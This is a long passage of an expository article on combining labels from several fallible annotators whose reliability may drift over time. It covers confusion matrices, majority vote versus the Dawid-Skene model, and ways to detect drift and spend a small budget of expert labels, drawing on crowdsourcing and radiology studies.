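# Aggregating labels from non-expert annotators whose reliability changes over time, using a small set of expert-labelled items

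## The problem and the terms it needs

Label aggregation means working out the correct label for each item from several labels that may be wrong. An item can be an X-ray, a sentence, a telescope image or a chatbot's answer. An annotator is any source of labels that can make mistakes, whether a person, a hand-written rule or an AI model. Engineers use the combined labels to train and test machine-learning systems. Epidemiologists use much the same statistical methods to estimate how common a disease is when every available test for it is sometimes wrong.

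A typical project has thousands of items and a handful of annotators. An expert can also label some items, but experts are slow or expensive, so the budget covers a few dozen at most. The labelling takes weeks or months, long enough for annotators to learn the task, tire of it or change their standards for what counts as a yes. To find the true label of every item, the people running the project need to know how reliable each annotator is and whether that reliability changes over the course of the project.

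Medical imaging is a standard case. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) wanted to train a program to tell malignant from benign regions in scans. Only a biopsy can settle the question, but biopsies are expensive, invasive and sometimes dangerous. The training labels therefore usually come from several radiologists, who range from novices to leading specialists and often disagree. In *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012) worked with a citizen-science astronomy project in which volunteers judged whether images showed a supernova. The true answers came only afterwards, from spectroscopic analysis.

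### Accuracy and the confusion matrix

An expert label, which many papers call a gold label, comes from a source that the project treats as correct, such as the biopsy or the spectrum. Treating the source as correct is partly a convention. Raykar and colleagues point out that even a biopsy sometimes cannot confirm whether a growth is cancer.

Reliability is a general term for how an annotator's labels relate to the true ones. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items the annotator labels correctly.

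A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes an annotator tends to make. Suppose two dentists each label X-rays of the same 100 teeth, 50 healthy and 50 decayed. The first labels 45 of the healthy teeth and 35 of the decayed ones correctly, while the second gets 35 of the healthy teeth and 45 of the decayed ones right. Both are 80% accurate, but the first mostly misses decay and the second mostly reports decay in healthy teeth, so their labels should be treated differently. When the first dentist labels a tooth decayed, the label is right 35 times out of 40, or about 88% of the time, compared with 45 times out of 60, or 75%, for the second.

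A confusion matrix keeps the two kinds of error apart. It has one row for each true class, and each row gives the probability of every label the annotator might choose. For the first dentist it looks like this:

| True state of the tooth | Label "healthy" | Label "decayed" |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 10% |
| Decayed | 30% | 70% |

The two correct entries have names in medicine. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual of the statistical programming language Stan, defines sensitivity as the probability of a positive result when the patient has the condition (70% here) and specificity as the probability of a negative result when the patient does not (90%). It also treats annotators and diagnostic tests as one statistical problem. Real dentists differ in these two rates. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023)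 fitted confusion matrices to five dentists who judged teeth from X-rays alone. Four were very accurate on healthy teeth and weaker at spotting cavities, and the fifth was much better at spotting cavities than at recognising healthy teeth.

Accuracy is most misleading when one class is common. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes an annotator who picks class 1 nine times out of ten regardless of the item. These labels carry no information about the items, yet if 90% of the items belong to class 1, the annotator is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Conversely, a heavily biased annotator can have poor accuracy and still be informative, because someone who knows the bias can correct for it. In a yes/no task, an annotator who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the project knows which of the two it has.

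### Drift, redundancy and independence

Drift is a change in an annotator's reliability during the labelling period. It can be gradual, as when a volunteer slowly improves, or sudden, as when someone misreads new instructions. An annotator can drift without becoming careless. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, one annotator labelled 5.6% of recent examples "annoying" in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day. The annotator's standard looks like it changed, though the rates alone don't show which standard was better. Attention checks may not catch drift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine image annotators who passed them but still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the two halves of a session.

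Redundancy is the number of labels each item receives. If three annotators each label the same 1,000 items, the redundancy is three and the project has 3,000 labels. This overlap lets a statistician learn about annotators without an answer key. If one annotator keeps disagreeing with two others who usually agree, that annotator is probably the weakest, provided the other two are not copying each other's mistakes.

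The formal version of that proviso is conditional independence, which means that, given the true label, knowing whether one annotator is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. If two annotators are wrong on 20% and 30% of items and their errors are independent in this sense, they will both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of items. Their labels will still agree often, because both annotators are responding to the same true label.

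The assumption that annotators' labels are independent given the true label is seldom exactly true. Raykar and colleagues, who rely on it, acknowledge that almost every radiologist gives the same label to an advanced cancer because it is easy to see. Hard items cause a worse problem. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project on marking names in text, where several annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names.

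### From clinicians to crowds

The standard statistical treatment comes from medicine, where several clinicians can record different answers for the same patient and often nobody can say which is true. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each clinician's error rates without knowing the true answers. The method uses its current estimates of the error rates to infer the true answers, then uses those answers to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats until both settle.

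In their example data, the founding dataset of this field, five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, working from a standard form. One of the anaesthetists graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart. Pullin and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, mention that they followed the original paper and did not model any effect of time. The field's founding model therefore assumed that this anaesthetist did not change over those weeks.

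For some decades the method was used mostly in biostatistics, with occasional other uses such as labelling volcanoes in satellite images of Venus. Paid crowdsourcing then made it cheap to collect large numbers of labels, including many for the same item. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for small payments, to get language data labelled. On all five of their tasks, which included judging the emotion in a text and the order of events, the non-experts' labels agreed closely with existing expert labels. Passonneau and Carpenter later collected up to 25 crowd labels per item for the meanings of words in context, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators. However, researchers using crowdsourcing knew almost nothing about the people doing the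 labelling.

The Dawid-Skene model is still in use, and *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) includes it among the established methods that a new one has to beat. Its two main assumptions are also still in use. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that annotators behave in a constant way and that their errors are independent given the true label. A static model gives each annotator one fixed confusion matrix, while a dynamic model lets the matrix change over time. Simpson and colleagues built a dynamic model after observing that two earlier models in the Dawid-Skene family had assumed constant performance.

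### What majority vote throws away

Many projects don't model reliability and take the most frequent label for each item, which *Perspectives in Play* (2025) calls the most common way of aggregating labels. This method, majority vote, is easy to explain and has nothing to tune. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) says that it can work quite well when most annotators are accurate and about equally so. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which voting beat more elaborate models, given 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

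With three annotators of mixed quality the case is much weaker. Every vote counts the same, so two novices who make the same mistake outvote one specialist. Voting also takes no account of which label an annotator chose, or of how common each class is. Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with two classes, the first making up 20% of items and the second 80%. Two annotators choose class 1 and a third chooses class 2. From their confusion matrices:

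- If the item is truly class 1, the first two annotators choose class 1 with probabilities 0.75 and 0.65, and the third chooses class 2 with probability 0.1. Multiplying these together with the 20% share of class 1 gives 0.00975.
- If the item is truly class 2, the first two choose class 1 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, and the third chooses class 2 with probability 0.8. Multiplying these with the 80% share gives 0.0768.

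The probability of class 1 is the first product divided by the sum of the two, which is 11%, so the majority is very probably wrong. This is partly because class 1 is rare, but even if the classes were equally common, the probability would be only 34%, because the third annotator is better than the other two.

The accuracy lost by using majority vote depends on the annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared majority vote with the Dawid-Skene model on simulated annotators, with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid-Skene recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often. The gap fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when none of the annotators was adversarial. It grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, an asymmetry that a confusion matrix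 can represent but a vote count can't. The simulated votes were independent, as the model requires, so these gains are probably near the upper end of what is achievable in a real project.

### What agreement cannot reveal

A high rate of agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels are good. Passonneau and Carpenter object that in agreement calculations "two wrongs make a right", since two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing. Suppose two annotators answer yes/no questions and make errors independently. If each is 80% accurate, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If each is 20% accurate, both are right on 4% and both are wrong on 64%, so they also agree on 68%. When the classes are balanced, counting agreements cannot distinguish the accurate pair from the inaccurate one. That requires either an assumption that most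 annotators do better than chance or some expert labels.

Few projects hire annotators who are wrong 80% of the time, but annotators often make the same mistakes on particular items, and AI annotators are especially prone to this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong, and found substantial overlap, with more between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

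The Dawid-Skene model treats annotators' votes as independent given an item's true label, so when votes are correlated it counts the same evidence several times. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case with three annotators in which assuming independence produces the wrong label with near certainty, even though the calculation uses the correct reliability for each annotator. They also prove that in some cases the method gets a constant fraction of items wrong however many annotators are added, even when every annotator is better than chance.

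Shared drift is a change that affects several annotators at the same time. If everyone starts misreading the same guideline in week 7, they may go on agreeing as much as before. Expert labels can expose the change only if some of them were collected after it.

### The running example

One invented project will serve for comparing the methods. It has 1,200 items, each with a true answer of yes or no, and the two answers are equally common. The items arrive evenly over twelve weeks, 100 a week, and all three annotators label every item in the week it arrives. Their accuracies are:

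| Annotator | Weeks 1 to 6 | Weeks 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
| B | 95% | 55% |
| C | 70% | 70% |

Errors are equally likely in both classes, so a single accuracy describes an annotator's confusion matrix at any given time. Errors are also independent given the true label. The project can buy 60 expert labels, enough for one item in twenty, and the expert is always right.

The analyst sees the 3,600 labels, their dates and whatever can be learned from the expert labels, but not the table. Averaged over the twelve weeks, B is 75% accurate, a little worse than A and a little better than C. But B's accuracy is not 75% in any single week. B is by far the best of the three for half the project and barely better than chance for the other half.

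Because of this difference, the same votes can favour different answers in different periods. Suppose B labels an item yes while A and C label it no. With the accuracies in the table, the probability that the true answer is yes is 67% if the item dates from the first six weeks and 12% if it dates from the last six.

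## Whether reliability changes, and how to detect it

In the running example, Annotator B's accuracy falls by 40 percentage points from one week to the next. Findings differ on how common such changes are among real annotators, and the largest study of crowd workers found almost no change.

### Crowd workers over months and over minutes

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk. Workers described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or verified other workers' questions and answers, over periods of three to nine months. For each worker who completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, the researchers compared accuracy at the start and end of their time on the job.

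| Task | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Verification | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

In the question-and-answer task, a worker's average over the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points.

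These accuracies were measured against other workers' majority votes, since no expert could check millions of labels. A change that affected all workers could therefore have gone unnoticed, but two checks make that unlikely. Hata and colleagues judged 1,000 items themselves and matched the majority on 98.2% of them. Six months later they had three new workers vote again on 15,000 items, and 99.3% of the decisions stayed the same.

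Mou and colleagues looked at a much shorter stretch of work, using the public dataset CIFAR-10H. Each of its 2,571 crowd workers sorted 200 small photographs into ten classes, such as cat and ship, with ten attention checks mixed in. Eighteen workers were more than ten percentage points less accurate on the second hundred photographs than on the first, and nine of them passed the attention checks. One of the eighteen was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another, who passed nine of the ten checks, dropped to about 15% accuracy for about twenty photographs and then recovered.

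Eighteen workers out of 2,571 is 0.7%, and luck can account for a few of them. A worker with a steady accuracy of 95% has roughly a one in 3,000 chance of losing more than ten points between halves, so a group this size should produce about one such case, plus some from workers who are less accurate throughout. Mou and colleagues searched only for declines, so their count leaves out anyone who improved.

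Most of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from differences in whom they counted and over what period. Hata and colleagues' workers all had approval ratings of at least 95%, and the 100-task minimum excluded most of the people who had tried each task. Those who do badly tend to leave. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 workers, the researchers rejected work that fell below a set score on the attention checks. Average scores were between 93% and 95% whether the threshold was 70% or 96%. But of the 267 workers who faced the 96% threshold and could see their own score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. Statistics on long-term workers therefore leave out people who get worse and quit. A lapse of twenty photographs also would not show up in an average over weeks of work.

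A collapse in the reliability of about one worker in 140 hardly matters in a crowd of thousands. A project with three annotators is much more vulnerable, because a change in one of them affects a third of the labels, and the project can seldom count on its weakest annotator leaving.

### Radiologists by the hour and by the case

Specialists' reliability drifts too, although the evidence depends heavily on the setting. In *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues studied 197 radiologists who read mammogram (breast X-ray) test sets at workshops. Specificity was 82.74% for readings between 8 and 10 a.m. and 71.70% between 10 a.m. and noon. Mou and colleagues cite this drop as a reason for modelling drift.

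This time-of-day difference is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. The conference version, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), describes 197 reading assessments, apparently one per radiologist. If so, the study compared different people in the early and late morning instead of following the same person through a morning. The researchers adjusted for experience and specialist training, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Specificity also recovered to 81.39% between 2 and 4 in the afternoon, before dipping again, to 73.95%, between 4 and 6.

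Records from routine screening show the opposite pattern. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 360 specialists on mammograms from more than a million women in England. Over as many as 200 consecutive cases without a 20-minute break, the share of cancers the specialists caught did not change detectably. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Unlike participants in most laboratory studies of fatigue, the specialists chose their own pace and breaks, and real patients depended on their answers.

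Whether reliability changes also depends on the task and the annotator's experience. According to *Fatigue hits inexperienced breast radiologists more*, a study of 18 radiologists and nearly 98,000 examinations found no effect of time of day on ordinary mammograms, but on three-dimensional scans, radiologists with five or fewer years of experience ordered more additional imaging later in the day. The thesis *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms* describes experienced readers who improved during the last series of cases while less experienced readers got worse, so an average over both groups could easily show no change.

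### What changes when an annotator drifts

Learning raises the correct entries of the confusion matrix and ends quickly on simple tasks. Hata and colleagues saw many workers improve over their first few tasks and then level off. Fatigue lowers the correct entries gradually, and rest can restore them. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours, whose rate of major discrepancies rose from 1% earlier in the shift to 2% in the last two hours. Sudden disengagement is more drastic because the annotator stops looking at the items, so every row of the matrix becomes the same and the labels carry no information.

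An annotator's threshold is how much evidence they need before saying yes. When it moves, one of the two correct-answer rates in their confusion matrix rises and the other falls, so overall accuracy may barely change. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, found this pattern in 2.9 million screening readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. Between the 10th and the 150th case in a batch, estimated sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9% while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%.

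Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes/no judgments, separates skill from threshold with two quantities:

- d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity), the ability to tell the classes apart
- c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)], the criterion, which is higher when the annotator is more reluctant to say yes

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the Norwegian figures, d′ is 2.83 at the 10th case and 2.82 at the 150th, while c rises from 0.21 to 0.33. The radiologists were about as skilled late in the batch as early on, but more reluctant to call a case suspicious. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour a changed threshold as the explanation for the English results.

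Annotators can learn and change their threshold for saying yes at the same time. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists took a second test after training with feedback. Their sensitivity rose by 11.4% and their specificity fell by 18.5%, so part of the gain in sensitivity may come from a greater readiness to say yes. The two tests also used different cases, which could explain some of the change.

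New guidelines usually cause a sudden change on a known date, and they can also change the correct answer. If new guidelines take effect in week 7, an item correctly labelled "no" in week 6 may become a "yes", making its week 6 expert label out of date.

Shared drift can come from work schedules as well as from misread guidelines. In English breast screening, two readers judge each case, and *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, a trial protocol, points out that both normally go through a batch in the same order. If they tire, they will therefore do so on the same women's images. The trial had the second reader work in reverse order. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that this did not improve cancer detection, which fits their finding that sensitivity did not decline as readers worked through a batch.

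### When harder items look like a worse annotator

Measured accuracy depends on the items as well as the annotator. Suppose an annotator is right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones. If hard items make up 10% of the first batch and 50% of the second, accuracy falls from 92% to 80% although the annotator has not changed.

In the Norwegian data, for example, radiologists gave a positive score to 93.2% of the cancers among the first three cases of a batch, but to only 83.7% of those after the 66th. However, they also found cancers almost twice as often in the first three positions, at 7.2 per 1,000 readings compared with 3.8. Backmann et al. suspect that radiologists sometimes read a case first because a colleague had pointed it out as suspicious. When they left the first three positions out of their statistical models, the estimated decline became much smaller.

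Putting items in random order before labelling starts is the best protection against mistaking differences between items for a change in the annotator. When that is no longer possible, the annotator can be compared with others who labelled the same items. Mou and colleagues checked that other workers stayed accurate on the photographs where the eighteen had declined. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had a stronger check, because the two readers worked in opposite orders in half of the trial. Recall rates fell over the session in both orders, so differences between the women cannot explain the fall.

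### Accuracy on expert-labelled items, by period

The most direct test compares an annotator's labels with expert labels in an early and a late period. Of the tests described here, only this one measures error itself, and it works even if all annotators drift together. Its weakness is that it needs many expert labels.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the annotator's true accuracies in the two periods. A standard approximation for the number of expert-checked items in each period is

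n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change that is really there (the test's power). For a fall from 90% to 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 97 items per period. Smaller changes need far more:

| Fall in accuracy | Expert-checked items per period |
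|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | about 29 |
| 90% to 75% | about 97 |
| 90% to 80% | about 196 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |

The running example has 60 expert labels, or 30 for each half of the project. That is enough to detect annotator B's fall from 95% to 55%, which takes about 15 items per period. With 30 items per period, a test would miss a fall from 90% to 75% about two times in three. Detecting a three-point change of the size Hata and colleagues measured, say from 88% to 85%, would take about 2,030 items per period, which no project with a small expert budget can afford. A non-significant result from a few dozen expert labels is therefore very weak evidence that an annotator is stable.

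Sensitivity is estimated from positive items and specificity from negative ones, which is a serious problem when one class is rare. In the English screening data, about one woman in 100 had cancer, so collecting 97 cancers per period would mean following about 9,700 women in each period.

The choice of periods also affects whether a change is detected. In the workshop study, specificity averages 77.2% over the two morning slots and 77.7% over the two afternoon slots, so comparing morning with afternoon would have missed both dips. Trying many boundaries between periods until one shows a difference doesn't solve this, because every extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Even testing three stable annotators once each at the 5% level produces at least one false alarm about 14% of the time, if the tests are independent.

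### Hidden repeats

A cheaper test, which needs no expert, is to show an annotator the same item twice without telling them. Because the item is the same, differences in difficulty cannot explain a change in the label.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* used this method on two annotators who were judging whether phrases in research papers were annoying. In each of two batches, 40 items from early in an annotator's order were repeated later under new identifiers. The first annotator gave 61 of the 80 repeated items the same label again (76%), and the second 67 (84%). The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. These numbers show no clear trend. However, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels nearly doubled between the two batches, and the repeats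 could not test that change because each fell within a single batch.

Repeated items reveal inconsistency, which is different from error. On a yes/no task, an annotator who is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are independent between passes will give the same label both times on 68% of items. An annotator who always misapplies the same rule can be just as inaccurate and repeat every label. People may also remember an item and copy their earlier answer.

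The timing of the two showings determines what a repeated item can reveal. If B's errors in the running example are independent each time, B would give matching labels on 90.5% of items shown twice in the first half, 50.5% of items shown twice in the second half, and 54.5% of items shown once in each. If B instead followed a wrong rule with perfect consistency from week 7, the match rate would be 100% for items shown twice in the second half, but still 54.5% for items shown once in each half. Repeating items before and after the suspected change reveals it in both cases, provided that some short-interval repeats show how consistent the annotator normally is. If far more labels move from no to yes than from yes to no, the annotator's threshold has probably moved.

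### Agreement by period

Where annotators label the same items, their agreement can be tracked without collecting more labels. In the running example, A and C agree on 62% of items in both halves. Agreement between A and B falls from 77% in the first half to 53% in the second, and agreement between B and C falls from 68% to 52%. Each half has 600 shared items, so the 24-point fall between A and B is about nine times its standard error. This pattern also suggests that B is the annotator who changed, since agreement between A and C stayed the same.

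A fall in B's agreement with A and C doesn't show whether B got worse. Agreement would also fall if B alone had read a correction to the guidelines and was now right where A and C made the same mistake. If all three drift together, their agreement may not change.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) tracked agreement between annotators in a project much like the running example. Three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in a training round and seven batches. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with more than half of the drop between the fourth and fifth. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which is conventionally rated "excellent"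 and does not show the decline.

Agreement was only slightly lower for longer tweets, and it was the same for tweets that were hard for a program to identify as Setswana. These checks make harder items a less likely explanation but don't rule it out, because most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and indirect or ironic wording can make even a short tweet hard to judge.

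Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. When all three annotators labelled a tweet within one minute, kappa was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The annotators' labels were also furthest apart in time in the later batches, so the effect of the time gap is difficult to separate from that of lateness in the project. Near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the annotators sometimes sat together, although the project asked them to work independently. Without expert labels, the fall in agreement cannot show which of the three became less accurate, or whether all of them did.

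### Label frequencies and response times

Plotting an annotator's share of yes labels week by week is an easy and good way to notice a moved threshold, but it reveals little about accuracy. In *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists gave slightly more malignant scores later in the day, across 35,004 scans. The morning scores could be too low, the afternoon scores too high, or the afternoon patients more ill. Label frequencies can also stay constant when accuracy collapses. B, whose errors are balanced between the classes, says yes half the time both before and after the change.

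Long runs of the same label can be a sign that an annotator has stopped paying attention. In the Setswana project, the average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, most consistently for two of the annotators. With the final mix of 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral tweets, an attentive annotator labelling them in random order would average runs of about 1.6. A late batch with more tweets of one class would raise that average, so the growth is at most weak evidence of inattention.

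Response times are the least reliable signal, because both practice and carelessness make people faster. The Setswana annotators' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high, and the sharpest drop in agreement came after their speed had levelled off. Hata and colleagues' workers became about 25% faster at verification with no loss of accuracy, and the English mammogram readers became faster while raising fewer false alarms.

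## How many expert labels to collect, when, and on which items

Expert labels are the scarcest resource in most labelling projects, so it helps to decide how to use them before labelling starts. An expert can still label an item from week 3 in week 12, as long as the item is on file. But if nobody records how the expert's items were picked, nobody can correct for that choice afterwards.

In the running example, annotators A, B and C all label every item, so 60 expert labels give 60 checks on each annotator. In crowd projects, workers rarely all label the same items. When hundreds of workers each label different items, 60 expert labels may give only one check, or none, on most workers.

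### How many checks an annotator needs

If an annotator is 80% accurate, 60 random checks measure that accuracy to within about 10 percentage points (a 95% margin of error). Thirty checks give a margin of about 14 points, and the five checks available each week in the running example give about 35. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

Checks can also use up the annotators' time. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied projects that mix check items, whose answers are already known, into each worker's tasks. If a worker gives ℓ answers and k of them go to check items, only ℓ − k go to items that the project needs answered. The workers in their basic model estimate numbers, such as prices, and each has a constant bias. When the project first measures the biases on the check items and then uses them to adjust the other answers, the expected squared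 error of a final estimate is

(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the random variation in a single answer and r is the number of answers per unknown item. A larger k shrinks the second factor but also lowers r. The best compromise is a k of roughly √ℓ, or about ten check items for a worker who gives 100 answers. If workers differ in how erratic they are as well as in their bias, it rises to roughly √(3ℓ), or about 17.

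Far fewer checks are enough if a model estimates the biases and the unknown answers together, because the items without known answers then also provide information about the workers. The best k is then about ℓ/√n, where n is the number of unknown items. With ℓ = 100 answers per worker and n = 10,000, that is one check per worker. But this result holds only if the model is right. When Liu and colleagues fitted a model without biases to simulated workers who had them, the best number of checks rose to almost half of all answers, and joint estimation did worse than the simpler two-step method.

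Drift can also make the model wrong. If a worker's bias in each quarter of the project were unrelated to their bias in the other quarters, the square-root rule would apply to each quarter separately. A worker with 100 answers, 25 per quarter, would then need √25 = 5 checks per quarter, or 20 in total instead of 10. The rule is only a rough guide for yes/no labels in projects like the running example, which are limited by the expert's time rather than the annotators'.

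### At the start, spread out or in reserve

Checking annotators at the start lets a project replace a poor annotator or fix a confusing guideline early. It also uses up labels that might be needed later. Here are three ways to spend the 60 expert labels in the running example, with the approximate margin of error each gives for B's accuracy:

| Plan | Labels, weeks 1 to 6 | Margin | Labels, weeks 7 to 12 | Margin |
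|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in week 1 | 60 | ±6 points | 0 | no estimate |
| Five a week | 30 | ±8 points | 30 | ±18 points |
| Two a week, plus 36 after a warning in week 7 | 12 | ±12 points | 48 | ±14 points |

The warning in the last plan could come from the fall in agreement between A and B. Over the 100 items of week 7, this fall is more than four times its standard error, so the analyst would probably notice it within a week. Shared drift might give no warning. The two expert labels a week help guard against it, but they are too few to reveal anything but a large change. If there is no warning, the expert can label the reserved items at the end, spreading them over the whole project.

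Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, compared early and spread-out expert checks on real crowd workers, who judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. They kept 49 workers, who averaged 134 labels each, and had expert labels for all of these items. For each worker, they trained a model to predict whether the next label would be correct, and they varied how many expert labels the model could use.

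Every model received expert labels for the worker's first ten items. The remaining expert labels either followed immediately ("initial training") or were spread over the rest of the worker's items ("periodic updating"). With periodic updating and 15 expert labels per worker, for example, the last five came about 25 items apart.

| Expert labels per worker | All at the start | Some spread out | All at the start, with soft labels | Some spread out, with soft labels |
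|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56.1% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 61.8% |
| 20 | 59.6% | 61.3% | 63.5% | 64.3% |
| 25 | 64.3% | 64.4% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| 50 | 74.5% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 76.9% |

With 15 expert labels, spreading some of them out over time improved the predictions by 2.5 percentage points. With 25 labels, there was almost no improvement. Periodic updating helped most with workers whose pattern of right and wrong answers changed most over time, which is consistent with drift being the reason. A model that had expert labels for every item reached 80.7%.

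In the last two columns, the model also learns from items without an expert label. For each such item, Jung and Lease gave the model two training examples, one treating the worker's label as correct and the other treating it as wrong. They weighted these "soft labels" using confidence intervals based on the worker's record. The weight of the "correct" example is the lower end of the interval for the worker's accuracy, and the weight of the "wrong" example is the lower end of the interval for the worker's error rate. If a worker got 12 of the first 15 items right, 95% intervals would give weights of about 0.52 and 0.04.

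The weights also shrink with time since the last expert check. The first item after a check gets the full weights, the second gets half, the third gets a third, and so on. This limits the influence of an accuracy figure that may be out of date.

Soft labels with discounting mattered more than the timing of the checks. With 15 expert labels, they improved initial training by 5.2 points, about twice the gain from spreading the checks out. With 50, initial training combined with soft labels and discounting did better than periodic updating combined with them. These results favour spreading expert labels out when there are very few per worker, but give little reason to prefer either plan when there are many.

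All these percentages measure how well a model predicted whether a worker's next label would be correct. Jung and Lease did not test the quality of aggregated labels. A slightly better forecast of one worker's errors may change very few final labels when several workers have labelled each item. The comparison also lacks the obvious baseline of always predicting "correct", which would be right as often as the worker is.

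More recent work has tested checks that respond to warning signs. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitored the quality of an AI product's answers. A cheap AI model scored every answer, and a stronger model, which Li treated as the expert in this test, scored only some. The chance of an expert check rose as evidence of a decline built up:

chance of a check = floor + (1 − floor) × min(evidence / alarm threshold, 1)

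Checking in this way cost 21% to 28% as much as having the stronger model score everything. A fixed 30% checking rate cost 43%, but it was more reliable and detected declines sooner. On the faintest declines, the triggered checks did no better than a fixed rate with the same budget. Triggers based directly on the cheap model's scores either used nearly the whole budget or never set off a check, because its scores did not reveal the decline.

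Frequent testing also produces false alarms. When Li applied a standard 5% significance test after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A safer method keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. If nothing has changed, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often someone checks it.

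### Random items or contested ones

It seems wasteful to have an expert label an item on which all the annotators agree. Contested items are more likely to have a wrong final label, so expert labels on them correct more mistakes. But they give a distorted picture of how reliable the annotators are. In the running example, suppose the expert labels only items on which the three annotators are not unanimous:

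| Annotator | True accuracy, weeks 1 to 6 | On contested items | True accuracy, weeks 7 to 12 | On contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 58% | 80% | 74% |
| B | 95% | 90% | 55% | 36% |
| C | 70% | 36% | 70% | 59% |

Checking only the items on which annotators disagree can make stable annotators appear to drift. In the first six weeks, C appears less accurate than chance. In week 7, A and C appear to improve sharply, although neither has changed. While B is accurate, a disagreement usually means that A or C is wrong. Once B is close to guessing, many disagreements come from B's errors, so A and C look more accurate.

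Weighting removes this bias, provided that every item had some chance of being checked and the project knows what that chance was. Each checked item counts for 1/π items, where π is its chance of selection:

estimated accuracy = (1/N) × sum of (1/π) over the checked items that the annotator got right

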